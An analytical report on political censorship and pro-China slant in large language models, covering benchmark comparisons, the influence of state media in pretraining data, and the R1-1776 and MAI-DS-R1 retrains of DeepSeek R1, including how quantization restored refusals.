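Later GLM models don't consistently answer political questions openly in English. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, November 2026) examined a GLM model that the French company Mistral offers to its customers, and classified 64 percent of its Chinese answers and 47 percent of its English answers as propaganda or refusals. Mistral has no obvious reason to add Chinese propaganda to another company's model, so most of this behavior probably came from the weights.

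CAISI could have checked this with GLM-5.2, because it ran the downloaded weights on its own servers. Its benchmarks covered general capabilities, agent security, and cyber and biological misuse, but not political content.

### The Vals AI ranking

Ozerov, writing for the AI testing company Vals AI in October 2026, compared newer models from many developers. He asked hundreds of questions that called for facts, opinions or value judgments, in English, Russian, Spanish, and simplified and traditional Chinese. He scored each model from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, portrayed the government favorably by Western liberal-democratic standards, or sided with government authority on a question of values.

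His list of 25 models appears to run from most to least pro-China. R1 comes first, followed by Qwen3.8 Max, Tencent's Hy4 Preview, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. Five of these six models come from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Other Chinese companies' models are more spread out. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro is 14th, below three American models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Grok 4.7, from the American company xAI, is last.

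GLM-5.3 Flash's answer affirming human rights violations in China is surprising given GLM-5.3's sixth place. It says "Yes" and cites documentation by the United Nations, human rights organizations, journalists and several governments. But it is a single English answer from a related model, and Ozerov chose it to illustrate that Chinese models sometimes criticize China. Most models he tested, including American ones, were more favorable to China when he asked in simplified Chinese, and the difference was much larger for Chinese models.

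### Refusals from DeepSeek, doctrine from Qwen and Kimi

Aleph Alpha's benchmark gives a better idea of what the models do when they don't answer fairly. Six Chinese models gave balanced answers to 17 to 41 percent of its questions. Jarvis AI reports that Claude Sonnet 5 reached 70 percent and Mistral Small 92 percent. Aleph Alpha sells AI to governments that want to avoid dependence on foreign suppliers, so it benefits from a large gap between the Chinese models and the others. The benchmark's standard was evidently strict, since even Claude fell short on 30 percent of the questions.

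DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. Qwen 3.6 was more likely to mislead a reader. When Aleph Alpha asked it about censorship in the United States, its answer began with a fairly balanced description and ended with a defense of China's internet controls.

Kimi also tends to add official positions to its answers. When CEIAS asked four Chinese models about other countries, roughly a third of Kimi's answers on sensitive political subjects contained Party messaging, compared with about a quarter of DeepSeek's. Ozerov's results on refusals fit this division.

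### Why one model gets two refusal rates

*Model Audit*, which compares models' answers in Chinese and English, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5 percent of the prompts, slightly less than the 23.8 percent refused by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference from Aleph Alpha's two thirds. Aleph Alpha chose subjects that are sensitive in China, whereas *Model Audit* also asked about foreign leaders. V4 Pro often declined the questions about foreign leaders, citing a policy of non-interference, but there was less reason to refuse them than questions about Tiananmen.

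The refusal rates also depend on how *Model Audit* counted. It searched for common refusal phrases, which can miss unusually worded refusals. It also appears to count a prompt as refused if the model refused it in either language. If so, between 11 and 22.5 percent of V4 Pro's individual answers were refusals.

Rankings can also change with how a tester scores refusals. In Ozerov's chart, refusals can count as 0, count as +1 or be left out. Suppose one model refuses two thirds of the questions and averages −0.3 on the rest, while another never refuses and averages +0.2. The first model scores lower than the second if refusals count as 0 or are left out, but higher if they count as +1.

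| Treatment of refusals | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Left out | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| Score of +1 | +0.57 | +0.20 |

The first model looks less pro-China under two of the rules and far more pro-China under the third, even though its answers are the same. A model like V4 Pro could move a long way up or down such a ranking just because the rule changed.

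Testers also give their judges different tasks. CAISI's score counts agreement with listed talking points. The judge in *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs* looks for refusals and omitted facts as well as answers in line with Party ideals. An evasive answer that repeats no talking points could pass the first test and fail the second. This difference matters more in Chinese, where evasion is more common. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Chinese models deflected 23 percent of political requests in Chinese without clearly refusing, compared with 2 percent in English.

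Mistral's models show how much answers can depend on the language of the question alone. Mendès France reports that Mistral Medium denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers when asked in Chinese, but never when asked in French or English. A test only in Chinese could rank this French model alongside the strictest Chinese ones.

The form of the request also affects how models answer. Ozerov's results changed, sometimes substantially, when he forced models to answer yes or no. When he ran Chinese models inside software for coding agents, they typically refused less and endorsed official positions less often.

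### How much room the rules leave

The Chinese models agree most closely about Taiwan. CEIAS found that none of the four models it tested, which included Qwen and GLM, would treat Taiwan as a country in any context. All six Chinese models in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* also failed its benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty. Of these, R1 and Qwen3 Max passed none of the ten questions in either language, while MiniMax M2 passed five in Chinese and six in English. One would expect such agreement from rules that explicitly protect national unity.

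On topics other than Taiwan, the companies seem to have more freedom. The rules require a model to refuse some questions and answer others acceptably, but they let the developer choose the training examples and rewards. DeepSeek's frequent refusals and the official positions in Kimi's and Qwen's answers could therefore result from different ways of passing the same assessment. A company can also change its approach between releases, as seems to have happened with the two GLM models.

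Kimi's English answers may be another sign of this freedom, since the national standard's tests also cover English. The standard took effect only five days before K2 Thinking's release, so Moonshot may have trained the model before the company had to apply that requirement. But an English answer can pass the assessment without repeating a slogan, as long as it avoids the prohibited content.

Not every difference between models reflects a decision by the developer. The companies use different pretraining text, and training examples written by another company's models can introduce official positions. Aleph Alpha found the Party line in 17 percent of answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia. It attributes this to about 3,500 training examples written by DeepSeek and Qwen models, out of 9.3 million. This explanation is an inference, but the Taiwan experiment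 makes it plausible that so few examples could have an effect.

Nvidia and Mistral don't have to train their models to satisfy Chinese assessors, so the official Chinese positions in their models are probably accidental. Some of the official positions that Kimi and GLM repeat could be accidental too. None of these tests compared Kimi's or GLM's chat models with their base models, so the results don't show which slants were already in the base models and which came from post-training.

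## What the pretraining data contribute

Chinese censors delete criticism from the web while state media publish large amounts of text, so a base model may learn mostly the official version of events. It could repeat that version even if its developer wrote no political training examples.

Researchers can test this explanation on American models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to satisfy Chinese regulators, but their models probably learned Chinese from much of the same web text. If their answers in Chinese favor Beijing, deliberate training is probably not the cause.

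### State media in an open training set

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies. The researchers looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open training set drawn from web crawls that contains 189.5 million Chinese documents. They compared each document with articles scripted by the Party's Publicity Department and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an official app for studying Party doctrine.

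A page on the study's companion website, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, explains the matching. The researchers split each text into five-word sequences and counted them. For two texts with counts a and b, they calculated the cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The score is 0 if the texts share no sequences and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. Two texts of equal length with no repeated sequences score 0.2 if they share a fifth of their sequences, so a match could be a page that reprinted only part of a state article.

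About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched, which is roughly 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. The rate was much higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, and reached 24 percent for keywords about the Party's plenums, the full meetings of its Central Committee. These higher rates matter more for political questions, because a model learns how to write about the Party mainly from documents that mention it.

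CulturaX can't show what data companies used, so the researchers gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media and asked them to complete each one. The models reproduced the second half 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as for phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. *Memorization Evidence*, another page on the companion site, shows that the test accepted fairly loose matches, but a model that had never seen a phrase would rarely come that close.

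Newer models, including some from DeepSeek and Alibaba, reproduced more. Part of that rise may come from the method, because the researchers looked for the phrase anywhere in the answer and the newer models could write answers four times as long, which made a match more likely.

### Adding state media to a Llama model

To test how such text affects a model, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Meta's Llama-2-13b in separate runs on scripted state media, other articles from state-controlled media, and general web text from CulturaX. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, they chose Llama-2-13b because its training data contained little or no Chinese state media. They compared each model's answers with those of a version without the extra pretraining.

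After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80 percent of comparisons in Chinese. The figure would have been about 50 percent if the articles had made no difference. The original model described China as an autocracy, but after retraining on 64,000 articles, it described China as a democracy and used the Party's phrase "people's democracy".

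*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that all three kinds of text made the answers more favorable, though scripted media had the strongest effect. A developer can therefore end up with a slanted model without selecting state media. The effect also spread to other languages, most of all to Japanese and traditional Chinese, whose scripts overlap with the simplified characters used on the mainland.

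The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary pretraining. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* cautions that recently added documents influence a model more. CulturaX contains nearly 500 times as many matching documents as the 6,400 in the experiment, but they are mixed with 186 million other Chinese documents. The 80 percent figure shows how often the answers were more favorable, not by how much. The experiment measured only favorability, so it can't show that training on state media makes a model refuse.

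### American models in other languages

Waight and colleagues next asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine bilingual annotators compared the answers in a blinded evaluation.

In *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, annotators rated the Chinese answer as more favorable to China in 75.3 percent of comparisons. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 percent, so the models weren't simply more positive in Chinese.

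The pattern also appeared in answers to 822 political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT in Chinese. AI models judged the Chinese answer more favorable to the government than the English one in nearly 75 percent of cases for Claude 3 Sonnet and about 68 percent for GPT-4o.

The last of the six studies covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their main language. The researchers asked about each country's leaders and institutions in that language and in English, then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. In the countries rated worst for press freedom, Claude 3 Sonnet's answers were more favorable in the local language than in English 75 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent in the countries rated best.

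Anthropic has no obvious reason to train Claude to describe dozens of governments favorably in their own languages, so the training text is a more likely cause. But the result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom may also have less text online. A model trained on little text in a language may give bland answers that look favorable beside critical English ones. Chinese text is plentiful, so this objection is weaker for China.

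### One language in two scripts

Translating a question can change its meaning. Ahmed and colleagues reduced this problem by asking the same questions in simplified Chinese characters, which are used in mainland China, and in traditional characters. A question can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, but a model receives different tokens and may draw on different training text.

The researchers tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked each model to "tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects, including censored keywords and political prisoners, and 491 ordinary nouns as a control. They made each request ten times. When they asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs, its answer in simplified characters mentioned "tense relations" with Han people, while its answer in traditional characters described camps, surveillance and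 genocide.

The answers were scored with a classifier trained to distinguish Baidu Baike, a censored online encyclopedia, from Chinese Wikipedia. It correctly sorted 91 percent of a separate set of news articles. Answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and two versions of Gemini resembled censored text significantly more often in simplified characters. Llama showed the same difference on ordinary nouns, so the difference was specific to sensitive subjects only in the other three models. The two Claude models showed the opposite pattern, with almost none of their simplified answers classified as censored.

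Five of the seven models refused more often in traditional characters than in simplified, with 9,835 refusals in total against 7,850. This doesn't fit well with the theory that censored text teaches models to refuse, since one would then expect more refusals in simplified, the script used in mainland China. Ahmed and colleagues count a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of censorship bias. But their study is better evidence that pretraining affects what a model says than that it affects whether the model answers.

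### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu compared Chinese models with American ones. They took their 145 questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked, and events that censors had suppressed on social media. They asked nine models each question in 100 separate conversations, though they couldn't complete that many with Baidu's Ernie Bot.

Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. An answer about the journalist Gao Yu, for example, had to mention her arrest. The table gives results for questions in Chinese. The inaccuracy rates come from the regression in their supplement, averaged over the settings they tried. The last column is calculated on the assumption that the published rates are shares of all responses.

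| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Inaccurate when it didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% | 21% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% | 35% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 18% | 26% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 2% | 10% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Llama 2 (two versions) | 1–3% | Not measured | – |

The refusal gap is large, but the inaccuracy gap is less consistent. Only DeepSeek and Ernie Bot were significantly less accurate than GPT-3.5. BaiChuan looks as accurate as the American models in the third column, but it refused most questions, so it had fewer chances to be wrong. The scoring agreed with human judgments only 83 percent of the time.

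Some inaccurate answers disputed the question, and others left out the main facts. One Chinese model invented an answer, describing the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. A model trained on little text about Liu might make this up, and Pan and Xu accept in a note to the paper that sparse training data can cause such errors.

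Gaps in the models' knowledge may also have raised the refusal rates. The researchers counted a short reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot", "I do not know" or "I do not have". A model that briefly answered "I do not know" because its training data didn't cover a village protest would therefore count as refusing.

### How well the comparisons separate the causes

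When Pan and Xu repeated the questions in English, they found that language affected refusals less than a model's country of origin did. If training text alone explained the gap, Chinese models should have become much more open in English.

This weakens the pretraining explanation but doesn't rule it out. The Llama experiment showed that a slant from Chinese text can carry over to other languages, so a model's English answers may still reflect its Chinese training data. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region also influences its choice of training data and languages as well as its moderation policies. Chinese developers may use more Chinese text than American developers do, and Chinese rules require them to screen it.

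Pan and Xu also analyzed 30 less sensitive questions separately, on topics such as Mao Zedong, the charity law and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. Weak technology or different customer preferences should have affected these answers too, so neither explains the full gap.

But this comparison can't separate the effects of post-training from those of censored pretraining text. The researchers checked that information about the 30 subjects was available on Baidu, a censored search engine, so a model could have learned plenty about them from the Chinese web. Even a model with no political post-training might do better on them than on subjects that censors had erased.

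ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the 2023 rules took effect, refused far less than the other three. Chinese censors had already been deleting posts for many years, so if their deletions were the main cause of refusals, ChatGLM should have refused often too. American models showed little change over the same period. However, ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins may explain why it refused less.

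They also caution that their study is observational and doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals. They didn't vary the wording of each question, and calling Ai Weiwei an artist instead of a pro-democracy activist might change the answer. They also used APIs to query the models, so service filters may have contributed to some results.

### Missing facts, official framing and fixed refusals

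Pretraining best explains gaps in knowledge about events that are little known outside China. The Tiananmen massacre is widely known, and Qwen3.5's base model could describe it. A lack of knowledge doesn't easily explain why DeepSeek had the highest inaccuracy rate, since it is much more advanced than the Chinese models from 2023.

Pretraining data probably also affect how a model frames political issues. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied three model families with public and mostly English training data. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated strongly with those of the models (r = 0.88). The correlation was already present in most base models and persisted through post-training. The study doesn't cover China, but it supports the idea that a model can absorb a political position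 from its corpus.

Pretraining can also explain part of the difference between a model's answers in different languages, since American models show it too. It could supply the wording of official slogans as well. But GPT-4o can complete phrases from state media and still refused almost none of Pan and Xu's questions, so the ability to reproduce official wording is evidently not enough to make a model use it in place of an answer.

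Refusals are harder to attribute to pretraining. American models sometimes refuse to criticize China's leaders. Osmonbekov reports that in the Oversight Board's tests, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping, and in one case answered that such criticism could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. The model probably learned about Chinese law from its pretraining text. But information about the risks of speech in China doesn't by itself make a model refuse. Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the board's requests for political criticism, while Gemini 3 Pro, from the same company, refused three of the five about Xi.

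Gaps in the pretraining data also can't explain refusals on subjects that the Chinese web covers thoroughly. For example, DeepSeek refused when Pan and Xu asked it for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao may have been the reason. A filter, or post-training that taught the model to refuse too broadly, could cause such a refusal.

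Pretraining explains suppressed reasoning even less well, because models learn to use a reasoning section only in post-training. It also can't explain why R1-0528 is so much stricter than R1 in Chinese, because DeepSeek built both on the same base model.

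## Retraining R1 to answer: R1-1776 and MAI-DS-R1

Two American companies have trained R1 further to remove its political content controls. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released R1-1776 in February 2025, and Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1 in April. Both are based on the full 671-billion-parameter model, and anyone can download the weights. Neither company repeated the pretraining, so the two models show how much of R1's behavior later training can change.

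### How Perplexity built R1-1776

Perplexity hired experts who named about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. It then built a classifier to recognize questions on these topics in several languages. According to the company's account, quoted in Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, Perplexity searched user questions that it had permission to train on, kept those that the classifier flagged with high confidence, and removed any that contained personal information. This left 40,000 prompts, about 130 per topic on average.

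Perplexity then paired each prompt with a factual answer that included reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the pairs, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*. R1 normally leaves its reasoning section empty on these subjects, so the examples taught it to reason about them as well as to answer. Perplexity said that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of its biggest challenges, but The Decoder notes in *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* that the company didn't disclose its sources.

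eWeek describes one result. Asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's stock price, the original R1 made no financial prediction and restated China's claim to the island. R1-1776 gave a detailed financial analysis that included the risk of Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks.

In Perplexity's own test of over 1,000 multilingual examples, human and AI judges rated every answer from R1-1776 as uncensored, whereas the original R1 had censored about 85 percent. Perplexity also compared the models on four standard benchmarks, and three of the scores differed by only a few tenths of a percentage point. On the fourth, AIME 2024, R1-1776 scored 79.8 percent and R1 scored 80.96 percent, a gap of about a third of one problem that could easily be due to chance.

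### Microsoft's larger retrain

Microsoft used more than ten times as many examples. *MAI-DS-R1* describes about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics with reported biases, plus 110,000 safety examples from the training data of Tulu 3, the open model that Rager and colleagues used to check their method. According to a data summary from Microsoft (2025), data collection ended and training began in March of that year.

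A model that learns to answer everything may also start explaining how to make weapons, so Microsoft used safety examples to train MAI-DS-R1 to refuse dangerous requests while still discussing political subjects. It then compared the new model with R1 and R1-1776 on about 3,300 prompts on blocked topics in 11 languages, 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, and standard benchmarks including MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages.

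| Test | R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on blocked topics answered without censorship | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Satisfaction with those answers (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| MGSM in English | 97.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| MGSM in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |

R1-1776 and MAI-DS-R1 were about equally willing to discuss blocked topics. MAI-DS-R1 scored higher on satisfaction, an internal measure of whether an answer addresses the question. But Microsoft wrote both the test and MAI-DS-R1's training examples, so the test may resemble those examples more than it resembles Perplexity's data. Because satisfaction measures relevance, a wrong answer could also score well.

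The two retrained models differ more clearly on harmful requests. Of the 320 requests, R1-1776 complied with 13 more than R1 did, which could be chance, while MAI-DS-R1 complied with 74 fewer. Perplexity's retraining, which removed the refusals specific to China, therefore seems to have left R1's weak safety training roughly as it was.

R1-1776 scored 8.4 points lower than R1 on the Chinese problems in MGSM, a mathematics benchmark with 250 problems in each language, which means it solved 21 fewer. Chance would seldom produce a drop that large on a single test, but this was one of the worst of about 20 results, so chance is harder to rule out. Perplexity's four benchmarks would not have revealed a problem that affected only Chinese. Microsoft calls the drop a significant regression but does not give a cause.

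There is less outside evidence on MAI-DS-R1 than on R1-1776. According to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*, no provider on the marketplace has served the model since 12 December 2025. Testers who want to check Microsoft's figures may therefore need enough hardware to run the model themselves.

### When R1 writes its own corrections

Microsoft had R1 itself write the reasoning and final answers for both sets of examples, even though R1 censored about 69 percent of the prompts in Microsoft's own test. If R1 had answered the training questions as usual, most of the political examples would probably have been slogans, and training on them would have strengthened the controls.

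Microsoft must therefore have guided R1 or selected among its answers, but it doesn't explain how. It could have made R1 reason before answering, which is enough to make the model answer most questions it normally censors. Or it could have generated many answers to each question and kept the uncensored ones. In both cases, any correct facts in the answers would have come from R1's weights, and retraining would have made R1 more likely to output them.

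If Microsoft gave R1 news reports or encyclopedia articles to work from, the facts could have come from those texts instead. The retraining would then have taught R1 new facts and changed its willingness to answer. Someone trying to tell these cases apart couldn't do so from the finished model's behavior and would need to know what was in the prompts when R1 wrote the examples.

Using R1 to write the training examples probably let Microsoft change the political answers while disturbing the model's other skills less. SFT changes a model's weights most when the example text is improbable under the current model, and text in R1's own style would already be fairly probable. This might help explain why MAI-DS-R1 kept its score in Chinese mathematics. But Microsoft's data also differed from Perplexity's in size and subject, and Perplexity's answers imitated R1's style too, so comparing the two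 models can't isolate the effect of using R1 as the writer.

The disadvantage is that R1's answers can carry its slant. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) gives the example of Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which the Californian company Bespoke Labs trained on R1's outputs. Asked about Taiwan, the model recommended an open mind and respect for differing views, then added that Taiwan is "an integral part of Chinese territory". Some of the slant may have come from the Alibaba Qwen model that Bespoke Labs started with. Microsoft warns that MAI-DS-R1 may also retain biases from the original R1. A filter that removed only refusals and obvious slogans from the training answers would have missed a reply like the one about Taiwan.

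### Were the new answers accurate?

Naseh and colleagues sent the 10,030 English questions in the R1dacted set to R1-1776 through Perplexity's API, and the model censored none of them. Given that result, its censorship rate on similar questions is probably below 0.03 percent.

They then checked the accuracy of the answers to 600 of the questions, 200 each from Reddit, Twitter and the machine-written set. They paired each answer from R1-1776 with one that the original R1 gave after being made to reason first. Two OpenAI models judged which answer in each pair was more factually accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1 in 58.17 percent of the comparisons, and o3 chose it in 62.5 percent. Either result would almost never occur by chance if the judges rated the two models as equally accurate.

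One question concerned Qin Yongmin, a Chinese dissident. R1-1776 described him as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for constitutional democracy. Both claims are false, and GPT-4.1 flagged them. The original R1 correctly traced his activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s and said that he founded the China Democracy Party and signed Charter 08.

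Both of R1-1776's errors connect Qin with more famous acts of opposition, which Perplexity's training may have caused. If many of the 40,000 examples discussed Tiananmen and Charter 08, R1-1776 could have learned to mention them whenever a question concerned a dissident. It had also learned to answer every such question fully, which encourages a model to invent details when it knows little. Both explanations are plausible but unconfirmed, because outsiders don't have the examples and the original R1 can invent details too.

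Each judge had to choose one answer, so a preference for R1 in 58 percent of cases doesn't mean that R1-1776 was wrong that often. A cautious answer with five claims has fewer chances to be wrong than a detailed answer with 20, and the judges may have rewarded R1 for saying less. Both judges come from the same company and may share gaps in knowledge. Naseh and colleagues don't report having experts check the judges' choices.

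Still, the result suggests that R1 already had much of the information it withheld and didn't need retraining to learn it, at least on subjects that people discuss in English on Reddit and Twitter. Once R1 gave answers, they were at least competitive with those of a model retrained on tens of thousands of examples.

### Official answers that remained in Chinese

R1-1776 did much worse when tested in Chinese. In early March 2025, China Media Project tried Perplexity's free version and found more nuanced answers in English but largely unchanged ones in Chinese. The Chinese answers still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China "since ancient times". They also praised the government's record in Xinjiang and dismissed reports of abuses there as false accusations.

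A developer known as xlr8harder got a similar result with 50 requests for text critical of the Chinese government, such as an essay about censorship under the Great Firewall. R1-1776 refused a high number of them in Chinese, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had translated the requests, and the developer couldn't check the translations.

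The developer suspected a "generalization failure", meaning that what the model learned in one language had not fully carried over to another. Perplexity took its prompts from its own users, many of whom probably write in English. If so, the retrain would have weakened the slogans most in English. Vagrant Gautam, a computational linguist quoted in BusinessGhana, points out that criticism is scarce in Chinese training text. A retrain with only a few thousand Chinese examples might not offset that scarcity.

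These results are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's test, in which R1-1776 failed on only about 30 of 3,300 prompts. If the 11 languages had equal shares and Chinese was among them, R1-1776 must have answered at least 90 percent of the Chinese prompts, even if every failure was in Chinese. The judging may explain some of the difference, since a long answer that defended the official position might have counted as uncensored. But it doesn't easily explain why xlr8harder saw so many refusals.

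### How compression brought the refusals back

A more likely reason is that the testers were using a different version of the model. Companies often compress a model before offering it as a service, usually through quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values so that the model needs less memory and runs faster.

Rager and colleagues tested this on R1-1776-70B, a smaller model that Perplexity made by retraining the 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1. They compared a version with 16-bit weights to one compressed to 8 bits. The compressed version refused ten groups of topics sensitive to the Communist Party, while the 16-bit version refused none. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed model left its reasoning section empty and gave DeepSeek's fixed apology. The 16-bit model reasoned about the question and described the protests.

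Perplexity's own service had the same problem. The company had evaluated the uncompressed model but deployed the compressed one, as one of its engineers confirmed to Rager and colleagues. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

Both disappointing tests in Chinese took place before the fix, so compression may have caused some of the refusals and slogans. It probably doesn't explain everything the China Media Project saw, because Rager and colleagues found that the compressed model censored English questions too, whereas the model the China Media Project tested had clearly improved in English. Perplexity's free version also may not have run the same model as the API. Naseh and colleagues also used the API when they found that R1-1776 censored none of the 10,030 English questions, so they either tested it after the fix or reached a version without the problem.

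Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, offer an explanation for how rounding can undo training. In a simple form of quantization with N bits, each weight w in a block becomes

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Δ is the step between allowed values. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 1.28. With 8 bits the step is 0.01, and with 4 bits it is 0.16. If retraining moves a weight from 0.500 to 0.503, 8-bit rounding returns it to 0.50 and the change disappears. If retraining moves it to 0.512, 8-bit rounding gives 0.51 and preserves most of the change, but 4-bit rounding gives 0.48 for both the old and new weights.

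Developers who retrain a model usually keep the changes to its weights small to protect its other skills, but rounding the weights can erase small changes. Zhang and colleagues studied models trained to forget certain texts. Those also trained to preserve other abilities retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After 4-bit compression, which rounds the weights, they retained 83 percent.

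This explanation only partly fits R1-1776-70B, because Perplexity used 8-bit quantization. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) finds that 8-bit steps are often small enough to preserve such changes, while 4-bit steps tend to erase them. Perplexity's changes may have been unusually small, or the political behavior may have depended on many tiny changes combined. A difference in chat template between the two versions could also be the cause, as it may have been in the tests of R1's distilled models.

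Whatever the cause, the compressed model again gave the same empty reasoning and apology that DeepSeek's models gave before Perplexity retrained R1. The retraining had evidently made that response unlikely without removing the model's ability to produce it.

### What the retrains can show about where the controls came from

Retraining worked, which is further evidence that R1's controls are in its weights, because changing the weights would not have stopped a service filter from blocking answers. The China Media Project's test of R1 on Nvidia's service also supports this. That copy called the unification of Taiwan with China a trend that "no force can prevent". Nvidia had little reason to add such a statement, and the testers found no sign that it had retrained the model.

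Perplexity's result also shows that fairly little data can change the behavior. Its 40,000 prompts equal about 5 percent of the 804,745 examples in DeepSeek's large SFT round. Neither company reports trying a smaller set, so the minimum may be much lower. Retraining a model of R1's size still takes a lot of hardware, and Naseh and colleagues consider it beyond what academic researchers can afford.

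But the small amount of data doesn't show that the controls were added late, during SFT or safety RL. Waight and colleagues shifted a Llama model's political answers with only 6,400 articles, although its original answers about China came from training on far more text. If R1 had learned its slogans from state media during pretraining, 40,000 factual answers could have replaced them just as well.

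Perplexity and Microsoft retrained only the finished R1, so their results fit equally well with the controls having entered at any stage of training. Retraining several models could provide better evidence. One could fine-tune V3-Base, R1-Zero and R1 on the same 40,000 examples and measure how many each needed before it answered freely. If R1 needed far more than R1-Zero, R1's extra post-training would be the likely reason.

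The retrains also don't show whether R1 had withheld a fact or the retrained model learned it from the new examples. One way to find out would be to ask about a subject left out of the training examples, such as an obscure protest. If the retrained model described it correctly, the information must have come from the original weights. Naseh and colleagues' questions cover 96 topics, but many of these are probably also among Perplexity's 300, and nobody outside the company can check. Forcing the original R1 to reason gives stronger evidence because it adds no training data.

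### Whether one slant replaced another

Critics accused Perplexity of replacing R1's Chinese bias with an American one. *DeepSeek and R1-1776, Censorship as the New Currency* (2025), a blog post from the week of the release, argues that the company had "merely rebranded" the bias and that the model's name, a reference to American independence, is a sign of the company's aims. The post does not systematically compare the models' answers.

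Naseh and colleagues provide some evidence for the charge. They used OpenAI's o3-mini-high as a relatively unbiased reference and had GPT-4.1 judge whether R1's or R1-1776's answers were closer to it. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1 in 69.83 percent of cases, again using answers that R1 gave after being made to reason. They conclude that R1-1776 may still be biased. The errors about Qin Yongmin fit a pattern in which the model exaggerates opposition to the Chinese government, but one example can't establish that pattern.

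But the comparison with o3-mini-high doesn't show an American slant. If Perplexity had pushed R1 toward the views common in American models, its answers should have become more like o3-mini-high's, but GPT-4.1 found them less alike. R1-1776 might have criticized China more than o3-mini-high did, or its answers might have differed in length, detail or accuracy. GPT-4.1 judged only which answer was closer to o3-mini-high's, so its choices don't show how the answers differed.

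The answers in Chinese are also evidence against the charge. R1-1776's answer that Taiwan had always belonged to China repeated R1's original slant. Other versions of R1 presented as uncensored did the same, according to China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025). *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) found that editing refusals out of open-weight models left their bias on Taiwan almost unchanged. Incomplete retraining can leave the official framing in place in a model that appears uncensored.

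The claim that retraining only reversed the bias is too strong for answers in English. When asked about Taiwan and Nvidia, R1-1776 gives an analysis, while R1 gives a political statement. The analysis may be selective, but the reader can check its claims. A weaker charge, that the developers' tests could have missed a new bias, is harder to dismiss. Perplexity's judges looked only for evasive or sanitized answers, so a one-sided attack on the Chinese government could have passed. Microsoft's satisfaction score has the same weakness, because a one-sided answer can be entirely relevant.

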